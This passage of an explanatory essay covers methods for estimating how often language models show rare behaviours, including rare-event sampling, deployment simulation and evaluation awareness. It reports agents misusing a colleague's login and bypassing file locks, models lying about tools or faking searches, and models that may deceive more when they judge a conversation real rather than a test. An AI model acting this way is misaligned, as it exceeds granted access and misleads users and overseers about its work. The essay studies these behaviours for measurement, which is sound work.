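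No method was accurate while using little compute. Xun and colleagues altered the model with little compute by writing system prompts that encourage the pattern, or by steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. These methods stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, each roughly the work of generating or scoring one response. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples kept improving and caught up after about a million inferences, but it requires first finding those examples by direct sampling. More elaborate training methods from earlier research generally did no better.

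Estimating the rate accurately takes about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}/q(S)$ draws, where $q(S)$ is the share of altered responses that show the behavior. For profanity in answers to "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?", the fine-tuned model had a KL divergence of 3.1, so it would need at most a few hundred draws. The best system prompt had a divergence of 25.1, so it would need at least 80 billion. With 960 draws, the better prompt-based methods misestimated rates by an average factor of 20 to 90, and most of the inaccurate samplers underestimated them.

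Fine-tuning with the largest budget gave an estimate of the rate that was off by a factor of about four. Counting the genuine examples collected for training is a better way to estimate the rate alone. A million direct responses contain about ten cases of a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about a third of its value. Altered models are more useful for producing many examples to study, and Xun and colleagues built the benchmark mainly for that purpose.

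They tested short responses and patterns that software can find exactly, and they expect methods that fail on these tasks to fail on harder ones. Two further tests support this, using a language model to detect encouragement of suicide and claims to have a physical body in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the main tasks, although both behaviors were more common than 1 in 5,000.

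### Approaching rare prompts in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost completely. Its method, RareTrap, varies the prompts while holding the response to each fixed, and needs only the model's outputs. The open models always picked the most likely token, so each prompt had a single response and all the variation was between prompts.

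RareTrap builds its prompts using a second, usually smaller model, called the surrogate, which represents each token as a list of numbers. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses them to set 40 points in the same space as those lists. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt. The prompt may not make sense, but its probability is well defined, and the same prompts can go to every model under test.

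The estimate then proceeds in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, and accept a change only if the response still reaches the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the responses reach 20,000 tokens.

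Each completed stage represents a probability of one in ten. If $k$ stages are complete and $h$ of the current 1,000 prompts reach the target, the estimate is

$$\hat p = 0.1^k\times\frac{h}{1{,}000}.$$

In one run with the model OLMo-3-7B, the thresholds were 479 and 992 tokens, and 38.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate was $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.385 = 0.385\%$, from 2,800 responses. The same number of responses to random prompts would have included about 11 responses that long.

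This method works only if the behavior can be measured by degree and altering prompts that produce moderately severe responses leads to prompts that produce the worst ones. It works well for response length. Whether an agent deletes a database is a yes-or-no outcome, so the early stages have nothing to select on unless the researcher finds a warning sign to score. The prompts in later stages are also altered copies of earlier ones, so 1,000 of them are less informative than 1,000 independent prompts.

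Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most single estimates. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these comparisons. They also warn that ties, such as two responses of the same length, can bias the estimate and that the method doesn't yet correct for this.

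The choice of surrogate matters more than these errors. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts drawn from its own token lists, but on an estimated 0.93% of prompts from the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures can be correct because they describe different populations of contexts. Using the same surrogate makes models comparable, and with Qwen3-0.6B the ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. (The paper's text gives 0.39% as the lowest, but its tables include 0.13%.) Eshra and colleagues say that none of these figures estimates how often the behavior occurs in real use.

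### Forecasts from the highest probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a behavior will appear in a large set of queries, using a small set in which it has not yet appeared. They first measure $p_c$, which they call the elicitation probability, for every query in the small set. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe after one response, but its $p_c$ is 0.1%, so the model will occasionally comply. For most tests, they chose a specific harmful sentence and calculated its exact probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation than drawing thousands of responses.

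The forecast depends on the highest of these probabilities. The method converts each one into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p_c)$, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log\frac1N = a\psi + b.$$

Here $1/N$ is the share of queries that score at least $\psi$. Jones and colleagues extend the line to an $N$ much larger than the sample, find the score that one query in $N$ should reach, and convert that score back to a probability. The straight line is based on extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three forms. The researchers assume the Gumbel form.

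In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p_c$ by a constant. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The values of $-\log p_c$ are 9.21 and 6.91, so the constant is $6.91 / 9.21 = 0.75$. For one query in 10,000, the forecast is then $-\log p_c = 6.91 \times 0.75 = 5.18$, a probability of about 0.6%. For one in 100,000 it is about 2%, and for one in a million about 5%.

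Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but they were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been off by a factor of several thousand or more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

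In a harder test, the researchers drew at least 100 actual responses to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts of the keyword's highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right about whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. In another test, they varied the system prompt and gave the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error was 5 points overall, but 14 points in the cases where a developer would need a forecast, when no system prompt in the small sample had made the model favor the bad option.

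A forecast based on only ten scores can change considerably depending on which queries happen to be in the small sample. The sample may also be too small to reach the range where the straight line holds. If only one query in 50,000 uses a trick that defeats the model's training, a sample of 1,000 will probably not include one, and the top ten scores won't reflect the trick. The largest set in the tests was at most a thousand times the size of the small one, while a widely used service receives billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the line extends that far, but they could not check.

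They also drew the small and large sets from the same source. They suggest that developers use past queries or a limited trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model and that users may find new uses for it. A forecast from last month's queries would then describe a population of contexts that has since changed.

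## Which contexts a representative record must cover

Drawing more responses makes an estimate more precise only for the population of contexts those responses came from. Choosing that population is a separate decision, and people who ask how a model behaves often don't notice that they haven't made it.

### Why no record represents a model as such

Coding agents sometimes do more than their users asked. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three agents in three situations. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file, DeepSeek V4 Pro misused the colleague's login most often. When a file the agent had to edit was locked, GPT-5.6 Terra got around the lock most often. When the user only asked a question, such as why some code was slow, Kimi K3 treated it as an order about twice as often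 as the next-highest model.

Which agent oversteps most depends on how common each situation is. On a general scale of overstepping from 1 to 10, Kimi K3 averaged 1.53, DeepSeek 1.50 and GPT-5.6 Terra 1.38, but Lim and Neo ran each situation equally often, and a different mix would have given different averages. The situation also affected scores more than the model did. Each model's highest and lowest scores across situations differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points, while the three models never differed by more than 0.43 points in the same situation.

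A claim about how often a model shows a behavior has to name a population of contexts, if only with a phrase like "English conversations on the free service in March", unless the behavior is equally likely in every context. In that case any mix of contexts would give the same average, but a researcher can find out that the behavior is equally likely everywhere only by sampling varied contexts.

### Candidate populations

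| Population | Where the shares come from | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user traffic | The service's logs | How often do users meet the behavior now? | Outsiders can't see the logs |
| Expected future use | A forecast of who will use the model, and for what | How often will users meet it after release? | The forecast may be wrong |
| Designed set with fixed shares | The researcher | Do two models differ? | The shares may match nobody's use |
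| Hostile use | Whatever attackers try | How hard is it to make the model misbehave? | Attackers change what they try |
| Near-empty prompts | The researcher | What does the model write with little direction? | Users rarely supply such prompts |

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about future use, and can approximate it by reweighting current traffic. If coding makes up 20% of responses now and the developer expects 40%, each coding response should count double and every other response three quarters as much. Reweighting can't cover a use that doesn't exist yet, such as work with a new tool, because current traffic includes no contexts of that kind.

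A designed set is better for comparing models, because every model is tested on the same contexts in the same proportions. But even a set made from real prompts can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in actual use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts collection contains real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. A new model may handle those prompts well but fail on others.

For hostile use, an average rate is hard to interpret. Suppose that one in 1,000 prompts that attackers try gets past a model's training. If someone posts that prompt online and every attacker copies it, the success rate rises from 0.1% to nearly 100% without any change in the model. It seems more useful to report the highest success rate that testers could reach and how much effort it took.

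### What models write when given almost nothing

Near-empty prompts may seem to avoid the choice of a population. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* used 36 prompts that mention no topic, six in each of six styles, including conversational openers, openings of explanatory text and bare punctuation. It also left out the chat template, the markers that normally identify the user's text and the start of the model's reply. Each of the 16 models wrote 16,000 responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and one of the models, in a separate run, labeled each response by subject.

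The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of responses and mathematics in 24.6%. The two subjects together made up 22.7% of responses from Qwen's models and 19.9% from DeepSeek's. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. Religious text was distinctive of DeepSeek's models but uncommon, at 4.6% of their responses, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and under 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

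These preferences were stable when the researchers split each style's prompts in half, but they differed between styles. According to the study's appendix, mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational openers and bare punctuation, while explanatory openings led to more medicine and biology. The overall percentages therefore depend on the population the researchers chose by giving six styles equal shares.

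The chat template also affects what models write. When 14 models wrote a metaphor about time in the usual chat format, most compared it to a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The researchers concluded that removing the template is the better way to explore what models can produce. That seems right for exploration, but people who use these models as assistants use them with the template, so they will see the narrower range of metaphors.

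Near-empty prompts are useful for identifying models and for finding faults that ordinary tests miss. A simple classifier correctly identified which of the four model families wrote a response 80.4% of the time, and which of the 16 models 49.6% of the time. In addition, 6.8% of responses broke down into repetition, and one repetitive passage by a Llama model contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

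### Base models

Base models raise a harder problem because they have no standard use. People use them to write fiction or complete code, or train them further, so no single service's traffic could supply the shares. The minimal-prompt study doesn't fill this gap because all 16 of its models had received further training in following instructions or reasoning. Removing the template did not undo that training. Phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" still appeared in more than a quarter of the repetitive outputs from both Qwen and GPT-OSS.

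One candidate is an empty context, with only the marker for the start of a document. The model then writes documents without a prompt chosen by a researcher, but the results will largely reflect the mix of documents in the training data. If a tenth of the training documents were insulting forum posts, a model that had learned the data well would write insulting forum posts about a tenth of the time.

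Another option is to take real documents, cut each at a random point and have the model continue them. The researcher can then compare each continuation with what the author actually wrote, which provides a human baseline. If the model's continuations contain threats twice as often as the originals, the choice of documents alone can't explain the difference. For a claim about one group of users, such as novelists, the researcher could sample the texts they give the model. Continuing real documents seems the best of these options for general claims about a base model, but the researcher still has to specify which documents.

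### Replaying the previous model's conversations

For an assistant with a predecessor, a developer can borrow contexts from the predecessor's users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced a method of this kind in June, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details:

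1. Remove account details and identifying information from recent conversations with the old model, then pick user messages at random.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any to the list of behaviors to track.
5. Label each response for every behavior on the list. The share of responses that show a behavior is the forecast.
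6. After release, apply the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

In terms of the weighted sum, the forecast combines the old model's $w_c$ with the new model's $p_c$.

The team analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviors, which another model labeled. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts before its release in March, then replaced them in April after improving the software. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the real rates, so the new forecasts were blind.

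### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's most prominent result is that its simulation correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Each case was a kind of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Results on Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of the same 13 cases. When Williams and colleagues included other misbehavior, such as deceiving users about tools, the simulation was correct 84% of the time.

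The 92% comes from only 13 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. Small changes were also much harder to predict. The simulation got 20 of the paper's 27 changes in disallowed content right, so it got only eight of the 14 changes smaller than 1.5 times right. Those errors matter less for a release decision, since a small change is usually less of a concern.

The team also forecast the rates themselves. These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

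| Behavior | Forecast | Real rate after release | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it had indicated were false | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Across the models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behavior with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast at about 15 or 7. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was underestimating the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

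Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the previous model's rates would have worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and its average score on the team's statistical measure was no better. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer for eight. But this comparison favors the simulation, because it includes only behaviors for which a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which behaviors those will be.

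To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly, the replayed and real rates would have differed only by chance. For some behaviors the rates differed widely, and this mismatch caused most of the largest errors. The team estimates that without the mismatch, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They consider it largely an engineering problem, which is plausible, but the improved forecasts have yet to be tested on another ChatGPT release.

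Replaying conversations can also reveal behaviors that nobody thought to track. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the OpenAI team's automated search of simulated responses would have found it before release. This is a single success identified in retrospect, because the team knows of no other significant new form of misalignment in the period. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

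### Simulating the tools as well

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent may read files, run commands and send requests over the network. The files may have changed since the original run. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, using GPT-5.5 as the new model and GPT-5.4 as the old one. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services.

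A judge model then compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. When the simulating model had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all the help, this rose to 49.5%, about as often as if the judge were guessing. The judge may still have missed differences that would affect an agent. In a second check, replaying GPT-5.4's own runs gave rates of misbehavior close to the real ones, which reduces this worry. The original run is also less helpful when the new model takes a different path, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

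### What a replay cannot show

In Altmann's terms, deployment simulation is a scan because it takes one response from each context. Like other scans, it can't track a conversation over time. The team reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments. But its labelers judged only the last response, so they would not have detected a problem that takes 20 turns to develop.

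The turns before that response came from the old model, so a replay misses any effect of the new model's earlier responses on its later ones. Suppose that the new model flatters in 5% of responses that follow a non-flattering response and in 50% of those that follow a flattering one. In its own conversations, the rate settles where $x = 0.05(1-x) + 0.5x$, which gives about 9.1%. If the old model flattered in only 1% of its responses, the new model's rate in a replay is $0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01$, or about 5.5%.

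Regenerating the last few messages of a conversation may not remove the influence of the model that originally wrote it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether conversations came from tests or real use. The answers depended partly on which model had written the conversation, even after the researchers regenerated up to nine of the final messages.

Users change too. If the simulation itself is perfect, the remaining error is

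$$\text{forecast} - \text{real rate} = \sum_c \left(w_c^{\text{old}} - w_c^{\text{new}}\right) p_c,$$

where the two sets of weights describe the old and new models' traffic. For the invented model A, the old weights gave a flattery rate of 6.2%. If its release attracted more writers, so that comments on users' own writing rose from 10% to 20% of responses and factual questions fell from 85% to 75%, the real rate would be 10%. The error is largest when the new contexts are also those in which the model misbehaves most.

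Traffic varies even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that a typical behavior's rate varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They now suspect that sampling only the most recent conversations would have worked better than sampling from a longer period, but even the most recent conversations come from people who were using the old model.

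### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so OpenAI also tested the method on about 100,000 conversations from the public collection WildChat. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. When two models differed on a behavior, OpenAI could identify the better one from the WildChat results 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

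The public conversations did surprisingly well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that people held them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user turns, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Yet GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in them about as often as it did in real use, though nothing in the old conversations could have pointed to the habit. Some faults apparently depend more on the model than on up-to-date contexts.

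Errors for six behaviors connected with long tasks and tools, such as claiming to have finished work, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In the main paper, withholding the reasoning from the labeler raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be chance.

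Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging the responses. Eleven of these models also appear in published results from Petri, a tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, rather than dangerous tendencies. They also acknowledge that their judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also from OpenAI.

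For now, an outside researcher can use WildChat to tell common faults from rare ones in ordinary chat. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 responses, an average error would put the real rate at about 4 or 24. The test compared WildChat only with ChatGPT traffic, and WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so the forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' services, and only those companies can check.

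Lim and Neo offer a method for testing coding agents that outsiders can use. They took 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, cut each at a suitable point and had the model under test continue. Another model played the user and invented the tool results for up to three exchanges. This lets the model under test influence what happens next, which a single replayed response doesn't allow. But the simulated user steers every session toward one of the three chosen situations, so the results estimate how an agent behaves in those situations, not how often they arise.

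### Who is missing from the logs

WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their conversations be published. People with something private to discuss therefore had a reason to avoid it, as did people who already paid for ChatGPT, who had less need of free access. SWE-Chat covers work on public code, so it leaves out agents working on companies' private code. Lim and Neo narrowed that dataset further to sessions with English prompts in which agents had written all the code. They also spread their sample across projects, because a random draw would have taken about 30 of the 100 sessions from a single project.

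OpenAI's private sample has gaps too. It omits Temporary Chats, business accounts, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Like any log, it also omits people who have never used the service. People probably choose Temporary Chats for embarrassing or distressing subjects. If so, the forecasts will be least reliable for the conversations where bad advice could do the most harm.

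Biologists have the same problem when animals effectively decide whether to take part in a study. Webster and Rutz (2020), in *How STRANGE are your study animals?*, report that sunfish that swam into funnel traps started eating in the laboratory sooner than sunfish caught with less selective nets. Capuchin monkeys that volunteered for experiments were more open and less assertive than those that didn't. A researcher who studied only the trapped fish or the volunteers would have misjudged the population. WildChat similarly attracted its users by offering free access to GPT-4.

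The acronym STRANGE lists seven ways in which study animals can differ from the population of interest:

- **S**ocial background
- **T**rappability and self-selection
- **R**earing history
- **A**cclimation and habituation
- **N**atural changes in responsiveness, such as daily or seasonal cycles
- **G**enetic make-up
- **E**xperience

Webster and Rutz ask researchers to design studies that reduce these biases, declare any that remain and discuss how they limit the conclusions. The findings should refer to the animals sampled, not the whole species. Reducing a bias can be as simple as raising a task by a meter, since some crows won't approach it on the ground but readily take part at that height. The Scientist's *STRANGE Framework Addresses Bias in Animal Behavior Research* reports that Webster uses several kinds of traps and nets to avoid catching only the boldest fish, and that the journal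 *Ethology* has adopted the framework.

*Ecological and social pressures interfere with homeostatic sleep regulation in the wild*, a study of wild baboons, gives an example of such a declaration. The researchers state that they chose their troop partly because it lived near a good trapping site and a road from which they could download data. They then give reasons to doubt that this affected the results, such as having collared 24 of the troop's 29 adults and subadults. A report on a language model could similarly declare that its users had opted in, wrote in English and attached no files.

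Such a declaration doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. Farrar and Ostojić, in *It's not just the animals that are STRANGE*, agree that sampling biases are probably a major reason animal studies fail to replicate or generalize, but call for a more comprehensive and cautious approach. OpenAI's forecasts are an example, since their largest errors came from the simulation software, not the choice of conversations.

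### Habituation and evaluation awareness

An observer can also change the behavior under study. Field workers usually deal with this by habituation, spending time near a group until the animals stop reacting to them. *Experimental evidence for delayed post-conflict management behaviour in wild dwarf mongooses* used only groups in which every member tolerated close observation, so focal animals could be picked at random without favoring the tamest. Animals can also need time to adjust to equipment. Webster and Rutz describe green turtles that swam less and fed more on the day after researchers attached cameras to them than on the day of attachment.

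A model can't get used to being tested through repeated runs, because it keeps nothing between runs unless the software stores it. Training might make a later version more likely to notice that it is being tested, if the training data include descriptions of earlier tests. Researchers therefore have to observe real use or make their tests hard to distinguish from it.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts of both kinds, and the best model scored 0.83. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. In Li and colleagues' own benchmark of 746 transcripts, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The wording of the question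 affected the scores, and wording that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

Models also remark on being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. A lack of remarks is weaker evidence, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Models may mention different clues from the ones a researcher expects. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), models that remarked on being tested never pointed out that an AI was playing the user.

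Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Many of the traditional tests had obvious features, such as exam-style questions. In some of the real conversations classified as tests, users were informally trying out the model, so those classifications were partly right.

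GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 26.8% of tests designed to detect scheming. Such mentions can also be rare in sessions continued from public material. Lim and Neo found that none of their 900 continued sessions contained a definite statement that the session was a test, and five contained a suspicion. A judge model rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals and clearly more realistic than scenarios invented from scratch.

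Suppose a model deceives its user in 0.1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes for tests. With GPT-5.2's rates of recognition, deception would appear in about 0.095% of conversations, both in real use and in replays. In a traditional suite that the model recognized 99% of the time, it would appear in 0.001%, which understates the rate in real use by a factor of about 95. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working.
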